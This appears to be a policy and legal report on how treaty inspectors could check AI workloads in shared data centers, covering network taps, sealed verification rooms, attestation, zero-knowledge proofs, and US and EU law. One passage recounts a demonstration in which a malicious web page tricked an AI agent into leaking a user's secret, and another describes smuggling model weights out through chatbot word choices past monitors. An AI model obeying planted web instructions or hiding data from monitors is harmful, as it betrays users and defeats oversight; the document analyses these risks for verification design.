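| Entrance | Inspectors leave phones, drives and radio receivers outside and use instruments that both sides have examined | A scan picks up an unknown transmitter, or an instrument's seal is broken |
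| Walk to the servers | Escorts keep to an agreed route, and staff cover labels and clear screens beforehand | A bystander's name appears in an inspector's notes |
| Server check | Inspectors choose 10 of the 50 servers by lot and compare serial numbers, chips and cables with the records | A server has an unlisted cable, or the tenant's job moves after the draw |
| Log search | The provider's engineer runs each search while inspectors watch, and both sides keep a list of searches | A result contains another tenant's account number, or the two lists differ |
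| Interviews | Staff answer questions about the flagged job only, and whistleblowers have a separate channel | A transcript mentions another tenant |
| Report | The provider can mark bystanders' secrets for removal but cannot change the findings | The file that leaves the site differs from the version both sides approved |
| Departure | Inspectors hand in their notes, and the provider restores normal service by a date set in the order | A notebook is missing, or a server is still offline after that date |

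The same rules would be easier to follow in Cluster A than in Cluster B, where the log search could immediately break the rule for log searches because almost any result might contain a customer's account number.

An inspector can read another tenant's name on a screen and remember it, leaving no record of the breach that day. To detect this, the provider could add a few invented tenants to the logs of neighboring machines before the visit. It would give a neutral custodian a sealed list of the invented names, so that nobody could later mistake them for falsified evidence. If one of the names appeared in the inspectors' report, it would show that information from those logs had leaked. A report with none of the names would be weaker evidence that nothing had leaked, since an inspector could pass a name on privately.

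The treaty also has to specify what happens after a breach. If every breach ended the visit, a provider with something to hide could stop an inspection by letting an inspector glimpse another customer's file. A better rule would be to seal the exposed material, send home any inspector who was at fault and continue with the remaining inspectors. If the provider breaks a rule, the inspectors should finish with the evidence they have and record what is missing, much as DORA's supervisors do when they can't enter a foreign site. The result might then be "unresolved", which would leave the flagged tenant under suspicion because of its provider's conduct. The tenant should therefore be able to submit its own records before the inspectorate reports to any government.

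## Checking a flagged workload without disclosing its contents

Once inspectors reach a flagged cluster, they may already know how much computation the suspect job used and whether it looked like training. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough. Heim and colleagues held that a provider can judge both from non-confidential data. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for MIRI, that such totals can't verify detailed rules and that data centers should record every workload so inspectors can check a sample later.

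The disagreement is largely about which rules a treaty should contain. Heim and colleagues made an exception for details such as training data or safety tests, and Cankaya has rules about such details in mind. For example, a treaty might permit only approved models and forbid using even those for fraud or covert influence campaigns. Suppose two Cluster B accounts send the same model the same number of requests, one to write product descriptions and the other to write scam emails. The chips do about the same amount of arithmetic for both, so inspectors can't use totals to distinguish them.

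A cap of 10²⁴ operations limits total computation, which inspectors can mostly check with bills and telemetry classifiers. Cankaya expects totals to miss covert AI development as well, but presents this as an assumption and asks readers whether recording every workload is too ambitious. Adding a rule about how computation is used would place a much greater burden on bystanders. In Cluster B, the provider would have to record every prompt and answer from all 200,000 accounts.

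### Recording the traffic

Cankaya's system captures evidence continuously and examines a small part of it later. It relies on network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable. Every cable between a group of AI servers and the outside world would need a tap, and guards and sensors would have to ensure that no traffic bypassed the taps.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes such a tap in detail. It would usually sit just inside the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic, so it would handle readable prompts and answers. The tap computes a fingerprint, or commitment, for each group of network packets and sends the inspectorate only these fingerprints. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as strands of glass fused together, gives the provider an identical copy of whatever the tap sends out.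 The provider recomputes the fingerprints to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. Each side can check the other's devices in this way, so neither has to trust a chip that the other supplied.

The provider keeps the content itself in the data center. For 100,000 chips running a chat service at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of content would take up at most 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. At the same rate, Cluster B's 30,000 chips would produce up to 378 petabytes. Most of this data is packaging around each word, and better data management could shrink it by orders of magnitude.

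Under this design, providers would have to store a year of content that they normally can't keep, in case an inspector asked for it. The inspectorate would learn very little, but tenants would have to worry about the price of the drives and about thieves or dishonest employees, who would find far more content in the building than before. Cankaya's working paper treats a government and all its companies as a single party guarding its secrets from a rival, so it doesn't cover tenants who distrust their own provider.

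One remedy would be to let tenants hold the encryption keys. Cankaya and colleagues allow for taps that fingerprint encrypted traffic, and have the provider store the keys for later. If the tenant stored them instead, the provider couldn't read its own archive, and the tenant would release a key only for a record inspectors chose. But if a tenant lost its keys or went out of business, nobody could check its records.

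Fingerprints can also reveal short messages, even though nobody can reverse a fingerprint to recover the text. An inspectorate could guess a text, compute its fingerprint and check for a match. When a chat service sends one token at a time, guessing each token would be trivial because there are only about 200,000 possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip, as fast as those used to mine bitcoin, could try every plausible phrase of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or making each fingerprint cover more packets.

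### Inside the sealed room

When the inspectorate picks a fingerprint to check, the provider sends the matching data to a sealed room. Cankaya describes this as a small group of computers inside the data center, possibly only three racks, connected to the outside only by a few closely watched cables. At least three computers of different makes examine each record, including one trusted by the provider's side, one by the inspectorate, and one by a third party.

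Each computer first checks that the data match the fingerprint. It reruns the job with the declared model and settings, and compares the result with what the tap recorded. Finally, it applies the treaty's rules, for instance by looking up the model on the approved list. The room releases an answer only if all the computers agree. If there is no problem, the answer may simply repeat the fingerprints that the inspectorate chose. If there is a violation, the answer can identify the fingerprint of the suspicious data.

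Rerunning a large model takes fast, complicated chips that neither side can fully vet. Cankaya proposes giving these chips the job's inputs but not the output the provider claims the job produced. A much simpler trusted device then compares the chips' output with the claimed one. A compromised chip can't fake a match because it has no access to the claimed output.

| Party | What it holds | What it has to rely on |
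|---|---|---|
| Provider | All the recorded content, and a list of what each fingerprint covers | Its own computer in the room, and splitters that show it everything the inspectorate receives |
| Inspectorate | Fingerprints of all the traffic, and answers about the sampled records | Its own taps and computer, and guards who make sure no cable bypasses the taps |
| Tenant | Nothing new | The provider's storage, and other parties' computers |

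Tenants have no computer of their own in the room, though an agreement could give them a say in who supplies the third one. This matters to them because the inspectorate's computer handles readable content. The inspectorate could program it to disagree with the others whenever a record mentioned a certain company, and the missing answer would reveal the mention. Each such fault leaks one bit, so Cankaya proposes agreeing on a limit and investigating if faults exceed it.

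The rerun also has to reproduce the original result exactly, or the computers' results will differ because of harmless rounding. That requires the same model weights, software versions and number of requests the chip processed together. Cluster B can meet these conditions most easily, because the provider runs one model there with its own software. In Cluster C, 1,500 tenants run their own programs, so checking a tenant's record would require having that tenant's code and weights in the room.

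What the provider records about each batch matters a lot to Cluster B's customers. Cankaya says the provider can log either the batch's size or its full contents. If the chip processed 64 requests together and checking one in the room required all of them, a sample of 3,000 records could expose 192,000 requests to the room's computers. An agreement should require the provider to log only the batch size wherever that is enough for the check.

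### How many records inspectors would open

Suppose that a share *f* of all records break the rules and that the room recognizes every violation it examines. The chance that a random sample of *n* records contains at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 0.1% of records break the rules, the chance for a sample of 3,000 is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a large data center doesn't need a larger sample than a small one. If Cluster B produced 10 million records a day, a sample of 3,000 would be 0.03% of one day's records. Even if 10,000 of that day's records broke the rules, the sample would contain only about three of them, and the other 2,997 or so would belong to law-abiding tenants.

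However, if the 200,000 accounts used the service equally, the room's daily sampling would open an average of more than five records per account each year, and about 99.6% of accounts would have at least one opened. With one sample of 3,000 a month, that share would fall to about 17%. Monthly sampling would still have a 95% chance of catching a violation that made up 0.1% of the month's records, but only about a 10% chance if the violation made up 0.1% of a single day's records and then stopped.

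Inspectors who suspect one tenant can sample more narrowly. The taps don't identify whose traffic they record, but the provider can list which tenant each run of fingerprints covers. Inspectors could then draw all 3,000 records from the flagged tenant. Because a dishonest provider could list forbidden work under another tenant's name, inspectors would also need some records from the other tenants. If 300 randomly chosen records from those tenants all had correct labels, inspectors could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of those tenants' labels were false.

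Cankaya relies on deterrence to make small samples sufficient, because a state that wants to cheat in secret can't risk being caught even once. This works only if an alarm usually means cheating. If reruns failed by accident once in 10,000 records, daily samples of 3,000 would produce about 110 false alarms a year. Cankaya recognizes the problem but leaves the procedure for investigating an alarm to negotiators. That procedure matters a lot to tenants, because it might end with a person reading the record. A second rerun, on different hardware, should happen before anyone reads it.

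### Whether a sealed machine reads

No inspector sees the innocent records, but a computer that a foreign government trusts processes every record in the sample. The best argument that this isn't reading is that it reveals very little information. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 3,000 answers carry at most 3,000 bits, equivalent to about 375 characters of plain text, and far less if nearly all of them are "no violation." Spam filters also process private email, and few people consider that reading.

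But here, unlike with a spam filter, a rival government chooses what the program looks for. The sealed room can run any program, and Cankaya counts it as an advantage that inspectors could run new software on old records. Inspectors learn nothing about a tenant's business by asking whether an approved model produced a record. But they could also ask whether the record mentions the foreign ministry's negotiating position, and even a yes-or-no answer would reveal something about its contents.

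It makes sense to count an examination as reading whenever its answer depends on what a tenant wrote. Checking for forbidden uses would then count as reading, but checking the amount of computation or the identity of an approved model would not. Cankaya's design can allow only programs that both sides have signed to run in the room. An agreement could go further and fix the list of questions before anyone collects records.

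Checking for forbidden uses would probably require an AI model that can judge what a text means. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does something similar for a company investigating its own service. In a demonstration with invented data, a user told an AI agent a secret, and a malicious web page tricked the agent into sending it to an outsider. An investigator program then examined the saved messages inside protected hardware. Its report to the company identified the malicious page as the cause and left out the secret.

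Before anything leaves the protected hardware, the system logs the exact text, the recipient and the stated reason, and the user can read the log. In a test of agents doing everyday tasks, the logging added 0.44% to the time taken. Tenants under a treaty could use a similar log to see what inspectors had learned about them, perhaps after a delay to avoid warning a violator. The prototype relies on the risk of losing users' trust to deter the company from cheating in ways they could detect, but a government hiding a treaty violation might accept that risk.

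### Confidential computing and attestation

A tenant could also prove facts about its own job without sending any content to a sealed room. Confidential computing encrypts a program and its data in memory and isolates them while they run, so the machine's operator can't read them. In a process called attestation, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software when it starts and signs a report containing that fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of a program they have examined.

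*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how an attestation can cover a result as well as a program. A public program *f* takes a public input *x* and a secret input *s*, and produces a result *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). The signed report contains one fingerprint of the program and another of *x* and *r* together, but no fingerprint of *s*. For the flagged tenant in Cluster C, *x* could be the limit of 10²⁴ operations and the dates in question, *s* the tenant's detailed logs, and *r* the word "below." The inspectorate would learn that the agreed program produced that answer.

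Inspectors would not learn whether the logs were genuine, because even a correct program gives a wrong answer if it is given false records. The program would therefore also have to check the logs against commitments that the provider or a tap made while the job was running.

Confidential computing is already in wide use. Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent out confidential machines, and Apple and WhatsApp have AI services designed so that the companies can't see what users send, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Nvidia's H100 also has a confidential mode. The standards for attestation are less complete. The Internet Engineering Task Force has published an overall design and a format for the signed reports, but the formats for stating the outcome of a check were still drafts in August 2026, according to *Hardware-rooted attestation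 for AI-agent evidence* (2026).

Attestation would have to prove more under a treaty than it does in these services. Gloria Z points out that a report covers one protected program, and the operator could run a second one on the same machine without disclosing it. An operator who diverted 1% of a 10,000-chip data center this way could complete 10²⁴ operations in roughly 100 days. The report may also leave out settings that change what the software does. Everyone has to trust the manufacturers, because whoever controls AMD's, Intel's or Nvidia's signing keys could forge a report. All three companies are American, so China would find their assurances hard to accept. Confidential computing is also weaker against someone with physical access to the machine, which the provider always has.

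Confidential computing is still very attractive for customers who aren't violating the treaty. A hospital that uses it doesn't have to trust the provider's staff, and an inspector who copied the machine's memory would get only encrypted data. But violators get the same protection. The provider can't read their content, so it can't disclose it to inspectors, and a tap on the traffic of a customer using confidential computing would record only fingerprints of encrypted data.

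Banning confidential computing would expose every honest user's data to catch a few violators. An agreement could instead exempt tenants that rent too few chips to reach the limit, and require the rest to run an agreed checking program inside the protected environment. At a limit of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, the requirement would apply to at most 57 of Cluster C's 1,500 tenants. Those tenants would keep their content secret from both the provider and the inspectors, but they would have to run a program they didn't choose.

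### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The holder of secret data computes a proof that a statement about the data is true, and anyone can check the proof without learning anything else. For example, a tenant could prove that a model with a certain fingerprint produced a certain answer without revealing the model's weights. The inspectorate's computers would never process the content, which is why Cankaya would switch from sealed rooms to these proofs if they become practical.

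The main drawback of zero-knowledge proofs is the amount of computation they require. Cankaya cites two systems published in 2024. ZKML took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove one run of a model with 81 million weights. zkLLM took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day.

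Proving every request in Cluster B would be infeasible, but proving a sample might be feasible. Proving a daily sample of 3,000 requests would occupy 28 A100s, compared with the cluster's 30,000 chips. Cankaya estimates that a proof for a model 100 times larger would take ten times as much computation, or about 280 A100s for the same sample. That estimate extends a trend well beyond the largest model that zkLLM proved.

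Another problem is that the proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use decimals and round them at every step, so a proof may describe a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed. Reproducing the chip's rounding inside a proof is still an unsolved problem. Most proof systems also require the tenant to publish its model's architecture, including the number of layers, which an AI developer might consider a trade secret. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture of one older type of network, but not yet of language models.

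Even a perfect proof would protect tenants only from the inspectorate, because someone has to hold the readable data to compute the proof. In Cluster B that would be the provider, which would still need its archive of prompts and answers.

### What exists in 2026

Nobody has yet built a complete system for checking AI workloads between rival states, but several of the parts exist.

| Part | Built or tested | Only on paper or unsolved |
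|---|---|---|
| Network taps | The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to record its traffic | Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of their tap in software, at a tiny fraction of the speed of a data center link, but not built it |
| Sealed room | Arms-control researchers built detectors that examine a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only a pass or fail | A room that can rerun AI jobs and that both sides accept |
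| Exact reruns | Cankaya reproduced a 4-billion-weight model's calculations exactly | Fast reruns of the largest models, and of training |
| Confidential computing and attestation | Commercial cloud services and consumer AI products | Proof that nothing else ran on the same chips, and independence from the manufacturers |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Single runs of models with up to 13 billion weights | Proofs for the largest models that match their chips' rounding |

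The most awkward gap in Cankaya's design is training, which is what the draft treaties mainly limit. Taps around small groups of servers suit inference, where the prompts and answers passing through them identify the job. A large training run spreads across many such groups, which exchange huge amounts of data. To monitor it, the design would need either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the cluster's fastest internal cables. It isn't yet clear that such taps would work at scale. Inspectors could still detect hidden training indirectly, if declared inference didn't account for all of a cluster's capacity.

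Reruns that tolerate small differences also leave the provider some freedom in choosing words, which it could use to smuggle data out inside ordinary chatbot answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Exact reruns would close most of this gap.

Outside assessments are cautious. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Baker and colleagues write that small, jointly secured clusters for examining evidence still need to be built. They expect states to be able to evade both chip features and external monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress.

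An attested program that adds up the job's operations is the option closest to being usable for the flagged tenant in Cluster C, since the hardware is already on sale. Someone would still have to write the program, both governments would have to accept the manufacturer's signature, and the tenant would have to run the program on its own logs. If the tenant refused, and only it could decrypt its data, the inspectorate would have fingerprints but nothing to compare them with.

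## Legal authority to inspect over a tenant's objection

When a tenant refuses to cooperate, inspectors can do only what the law allows in the country where the machines are. The United States is a useful test case because several of the largest cloud providers are American. The closest U.S. law concerns chemical plants, hotel registers, email, and phone records. A judge could decide that rented AI chips are different from all of them.

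### From treaty to warrant

A treaty binds governments, but many treaties give American officials no power over a private company until Congress passes a statute to carry them out, a rule the Supreme Court applied in Medellín v. Texas (2008). A treaty also cannot override the Constitution, including the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant. The Chemical Weapons Convention accommodates such limits by letting a country hosting a challenge inspection take its constitutional rules on searches into account when it decides how much access to give.

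Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, now part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, federal officials must first ask the site's owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge for consent. That person can refuse "for any reason or no reason." The officials may then ask a judge for a warrant, normally without the site's lawyers present.

A routine inspection requires an administrative warrant, which can be issued without suspicion of wrongdoing. The government must submit an affidavit stating that the convention is in force and covers the site, and explaining how the site was chosen, what the inspectors will examine and when. If the affidavit includes everything the act requires, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. For plants in the lowest-risk categories, the government must also show that the inspection won't bring the year's national total above 20.

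A challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant. The judge must find probable cause to believe that someone has violated the act, and the warrant must describe the place and things inspectors may search, including any documents and computers.

An AI statute built the same way would make routine visits to Cluster A easy to authorize, because its size alone would put it on the list. Inspecting a flagged tenant in Cluster C would be harder to justify. Probable cause means roughly a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. By the earlier estimates, an alarm from a classifier run on every tenant would almost always be false, so it would surely fall short of that standard. An alarm after a size check might be enough, but a judge would still want some reason to believe that there was a violator at all.

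Other parts of the chemical act would need rewriting. It keeps research, pricing and personnel data out of an inspection unless the convention requires them, but a suspect training run is itself research. It also forbids sending samples abroad for analysis, and a similar rule for AI would conflict with the MIRI draft's plan for off-site model tests. The president can refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, which might help a leading AI developer but probably not a game studio. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections*, a facility agreement for a particular site can replace the standard procedures. This provision would suit data centers as it stands, since such an agreement could include protections for tenants.

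### Who consents for the tenants

The act's consent procedure gives the site's customers no say. That makes sense at a chemical plant, where the secrets at risk are usually the owner's. On the invented campus, the provider could consent to an inspection of 1,500 tenants' machines, and the tenants might never hear about it. The developer in Cluster A could argue that it is an "occupant" of its hall. But under the act, consent can come from the owner *or* the occupant, so the provider's consent might be enough.

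Constitutional law gives tenants more protection. The Supreme Court held in Chapman v. United States (1961) that a landlord could not consent to a search of a tenant's house, and in Stoner v. California (1964) that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room. By analogy, the provider could let inspectors into the building and show them its own records, but could not open a tenant's files for them. It is disputed how far a tenant's contract with the provider changes this.

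An AI statute could require the provider's consent to inspect the building and the tenant's consent to inspect content, with a separate warrant for each if they refuse. Bystanders would still have no one to represent them at a secret hearing. Congress could allow the court to appoint an outside lawyer to argue for privacy, as the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance can.

### When a provider searches for the government

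Because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, a provider that examines its own machines for its own reasons can report what it finds without a warrant. In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology), Lu (2025) asks when a monitoring law would make the provider a government agent, so that its searches count as the government's.

The best guide is a series of cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images if they find them, but not to look for them. Several appeals courts have held that platforms that choose to look are not government agents. In one case, Facebook only had to state that it had an independent business purpose. Lu reasons that a provider could likewise report large training runs it already knows about. But the provider could hardly claim to be acting for itself if a law made it open training data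 or break encryption, which it doesn't do now and has promised customers not to do.

This would affect the flagging methods described earlier. A size check based on billing records is fairly safe from legal challenge, because the provider already keeps those records for its own purposes. A treaty classifier that the provider must run on every tenant is closer to a government search. Even a lawful flag might not entitle inspectors to look further, because appeals courts disagree about whether officials may open a file without a warrant when a program has flagged it but no employee has looked at it.

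Lu next considers whether tenants can expect privacy in the data they store. The Fourth Amendment protects an expectation of privacy if the person actually holds it and society accepts it as reasonable. Encrypting data is good evidence that a tenant expects privacy. On whether that expectation is reasonable, Lu compares encryption to a locked briefcase, which officials generally can't open without a warrant, and cites Supreme Court decisions that gave cell phones extra protection because they hold so much information about a person's life. Lu acknowledges that courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud.

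The main obstacle for a tenant who objects is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialed phone numbers in 1979. Lu expects it to cover usage logs and the amount of computing power a tenant bought, because providers use this information in their ordinary business, but does not expect it to cover encrypted content. Usage totals are therefore much easier to demand than encrypted content, but Lu recognizes that they may be less useful, because what is easy to measure may not be what makes a model dangerous.

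The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued since 2001 that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy. In Lu's account, Kerr compares decrypting a message to translating a foreign language or working out a code, neither of which the Fourth Amendment has ever forbidden. Critics reply that anyone can learn a language, while nobody can guess a modern encryption key.

Kerr's argument is strongest once officials lawfully hold the encrypted text. Inspectors would first have to get it from the provider's disks, and Kerr's comparison doesn't establish a right to take it. Kerr also thinks a company's terms of service should not count as consent to a search. Even if Kerr is right about encryption, tenants can still argue that the files are private for other reasons.

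### Chatrie and the third-party doctrine

The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* has since strengthened the tenants' position. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant ordering Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the bank. Google first gave them anonymous location data for 19 users, then more data for nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining this data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours and Google held it.

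Justice Kagan's majority opinion compared the location records to emails, documents and photos, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A tenant's code and files fit that description well. But the Court did not overrule the bank and telephone cases, so a provider's invoices probably remain easy to obtain. Justice Alito complained in dissent that the majority had left no clear line. He named Amazon purchases as records that should still fall under the third-party doctrine, and a tenant's purchases of chip time look much the same.

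Telemetry is the hardest layer to classify. The provider creates it, but phone companies also created the location records that the Supreme Court protected in Carpenter v. United States (2018), and most customers didn't know those records existed. A tenant could cite the experiments in which researchers inferred a model's family or the ages of synthetic users from power readings. The government could answer that a company's power use is not an intimate record of anyone's life.

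Using a probe or antenna could also count as a search. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house by pointing a thermal imager at it from outside, because the heat could reveal what went on indoors. A probe on a power cable works on a similar principle, but the ruling depended heavily on the special protection of the home. The Court has not considered whether a rented chip deserves similar protection.

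Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result in Chatrie but relied on property law. Chatrie could edit, delete and export the records, and Google had promised to keep others out, so Gorsuch considered the records Chatrie's belongings. This approach would give tenants' files strong protection but the provider's own measurements only weak protection. Gorsuch also thought a search occurred as soon as the government compelled Google to go through the data, which supports Lu's point about providers as agents.

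The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant itself was valid. That decision could affect AI inspections, because narrowing 1,500 anonymous tenants to 12 and then naming one resembles the police's three steps. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, objected that the warrant gave no criteria for the second and third steps. The police had first asked for more data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted. An AI inspection order should therefore state the thresholds for each step, or require inspectors to return to the judge before they learn any names.

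Foreign tenants may have less protection. In United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. It is unclear how that ruling applies to a foreign ministry whose files are on a server in Virginia.

### The hotel register

A cloud provider's customer list closely resembles the hotel guest registers in the Supreme Court case *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, arrival time and method of payment, and to show the register to any police officer on demand. A hotelkeeper who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Court struck down the inspection requirement, five to four, because hotels had no chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty.

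The remedy places little burden on the police. An officer can issue a subpoena, often a simple form, without probable cause, and the hotel can ask an administrative judge to cancel it. If the officer suspects that someone will alter the register, the police can guard it until the hearing, or get a warrant in advance without telling the hotel. In a data center, a freeze on deletions and cryptographic commitments to the records could replace the guard, so the provider could have a hearing without gaining time to change the evidence.

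As an exception, officials may inspect businesses in a few "closely regulated" industries without a warrant or prior review. The Court had recognized only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels did not qualify because, unlike those businesses, they posed no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" (Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015)). Supporters of an AI treaty would say that frontier AI poses such a risk, but the Court also looked for a long history of government oversight, which AI data centers lack. Little, in *Opinion analysis*, reads the decision as narrowing the exception.

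Even in a closely regulated industry, the rules must limit officials' discretion over whom to inspect. The Los Angeles law also failed to meet this requirement. An AI statute that required officials to select sites by a published size threshold, or at random, would meet it better than one that let them choose freely.

Justice Scalia argued in dissent that a quick look at a register was reasonable, because hotels would keep honest records only if police could check them at random. The same argument supports surprise inspections of data centers. The majority answered that police could still surprise a hotel with a warrant, and the chemical act already lets judges issue warrants without hearing from the site.

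Hotel guests gained little from the decision in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, because the Court protected the hotel's right to object and a hotel may still hand over its register voluntarily. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued in the case that identifying guests could expose people who meet at hotels for political or religious purposes. A cloud customer list could expose tenants in the same way, and they too would depend on the provider to object.

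### Orders to decrypt

A provider could also object on its own behalf under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually allow the government to require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information. Lu expects this to cover names, payment details and the size of a training run. A duty to judge whether a tenant's model could help criminals would be harder to defend, because the provider would have to give an opinion about something it may be unable to see.

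Lu also argues that forcing a provider to build a way around its own encryption would be compelled speech. American courts have treated some computer code as expression, and a provider's encryption reflects its public promises about privacy. A backdoor into every customer's data would also be far broader than necessary to find a few violators. The question came up in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a killer's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question.

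This is the least certain part of Lu's case. Other scholars argue that code that merely makes a machine work isn't speech, and a court could easily see a decryption tool that way. Inspectors also may not need such a tool, because a court could order the flagged tenant to produce its own records. An American company can't refuse by claiming the right against self-incrimination, which belongs only to individuals. Such an order wouldn't help much if the tenant was abroad or had thrown away its keys.

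### What the Stored Communications Act allows

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what providers can disclose even where the Fourth Amendment does not apply. It covers companies that provide the public with electronic communication services, or with storage and processing over a network. The Act treats content very differently from customer records.

The Stored Communications Act generally bars a provider from disclosing content it stores or processes for a customer. One exception is the customer's consent, so a tenant can usually block disclosure of its content by refusing, which the chemical act would not let it do. Federal officials can override a refusal with a criminal warrant. The Stored Communications Act also permits a subpoena for some content if the customer receives notice, but a federal appeals court held in United States v. Warshak (2010) that the government needs a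 warrant for email.

Cluster B fits this scheme poorly. The act also lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure. If a court decided that a prompt to the provider's own model was a message to the provider, the provider could consent to disclosing it.

The act restricts disclosure of customer records mainly when the recipient is a "governmental entity." Officials can use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, connection times and means of payment. Other records, which probably include detailed telemetry, generally require a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. A routine treaty inspection isn't a criminal investigation, so Congress would have to create a new kind of order for it.

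The act defines a governmental entity as an agency of the United States, a state or a local government. An international inspectorate does not fit this definition, and nor does a Chinese ministry, so neither could use the act's procedures to compel a provider. The ban on disclosing content would still cover a provider's disclosures to either. But the act would not stop a provider from voluntarily giving either one its entire customer list, which it generally could not give the FBI without legal process. Other laws, including those on data exports, might.

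American agencies could also use that gap, because the MIRI draft's sharing rule would let them obtain records through the treaty that they would need a court order to demand directly. If federal officials escorted the inspectors, as they do under the chemical act, and saw the records, the provider would also be disclosing them to a governmental entity. An implementing statute should close both routes by holding the inspectorate to the same rules as a federal agency.

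Network taps come under a different law, the Wiretap Act. Investigators need a special court order to intercept the content of live communications, and they can get one only for certain crimes and for up to 30 days at a time. A permanent tap on a data center would need new legislation. It is an open question whether a tap that stores only fingerprints "acquires" the content.

The table assumes that Congress has passed an implementing statute modeled on the chemical act but has not changed the other laws.

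| Layer | Legal process it probably needs | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Walk through the halls | The provider's consent or an administrative warrant; a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection | Whether a developer that leases a whole hall can refuse as its occupant |
| Customer and billing records | A subpoena that the provider can contest before any penalty | Whether an international inspectorate can accept a full customer list that a federal agency could not |
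| Cluster measurements | A reporting rule for totals; a court order for records about one tenant | Whether a judge can issue that order without a criminal investigation |
| Chip counters and probes | A court order for counter readings the provider already keeps; a warrant is the safer choice for probes | Whether Chatrie protects detailed telemetry, and whether Kyllo reaches beyond the home |
| Captured network traffic | A wiretap order for a listed crime; new legislation for permanent taps | Whether a tap that keeps only fingerprints intercepts content |
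| Content | The tenant's consent or a criminal warrant | Whether a court can make a provider build a decryption tool, and whether the provider can consent for Cluster B's prompts |

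## Conflicts with data-protection and data-export laws

A provider that obeys an inspection order in one country may break another country's law. Suppose the example campus is outside the EU, in a country that has joined an inspection agreement, and the hospital group that uses it is Spanish. Inspectors ask for a copy of a storage system that the hospital group shares with Cluster A, and local law makes refusal an offense. But the hospital group's files also fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which applies to organizations established in the EU wherever they keep their data.

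Under the GDPR, the hospital is the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. The provider is its processor, which handles the data on its behalf. A processor may disclose data only on the controller's instructions or when EU or member-state law requires it. A requirement under the host country's law alone is not enough. An unlawful transfer can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

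SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, faced a similar conflict after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain messages from SWIFT's data center in Virginia, which also held copies of European messages. After newspapers revealed the program in 2006, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian law by complying. By 2010 SWIFT had stopped keeping US copies of messages between European banks, and the US and the EU had agreed on rules requiring Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request.

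### Whether the records are personal data

The GDPR protects information about an identifiable person, so it covers patient files, most chat prompts and an employee's login times, but generally not a company's chip count. Model weights are harder to classify, because EU privacy regulators said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

Replacing names with codes may take records outside the GDPR, depending on who receives them. The leading case, EDPS v SRB, began with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). The SRB invited their comments and sent some to the consulting firm Deloitte,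 with codes in place of names. Only the SRB could match the codes to people. Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed.

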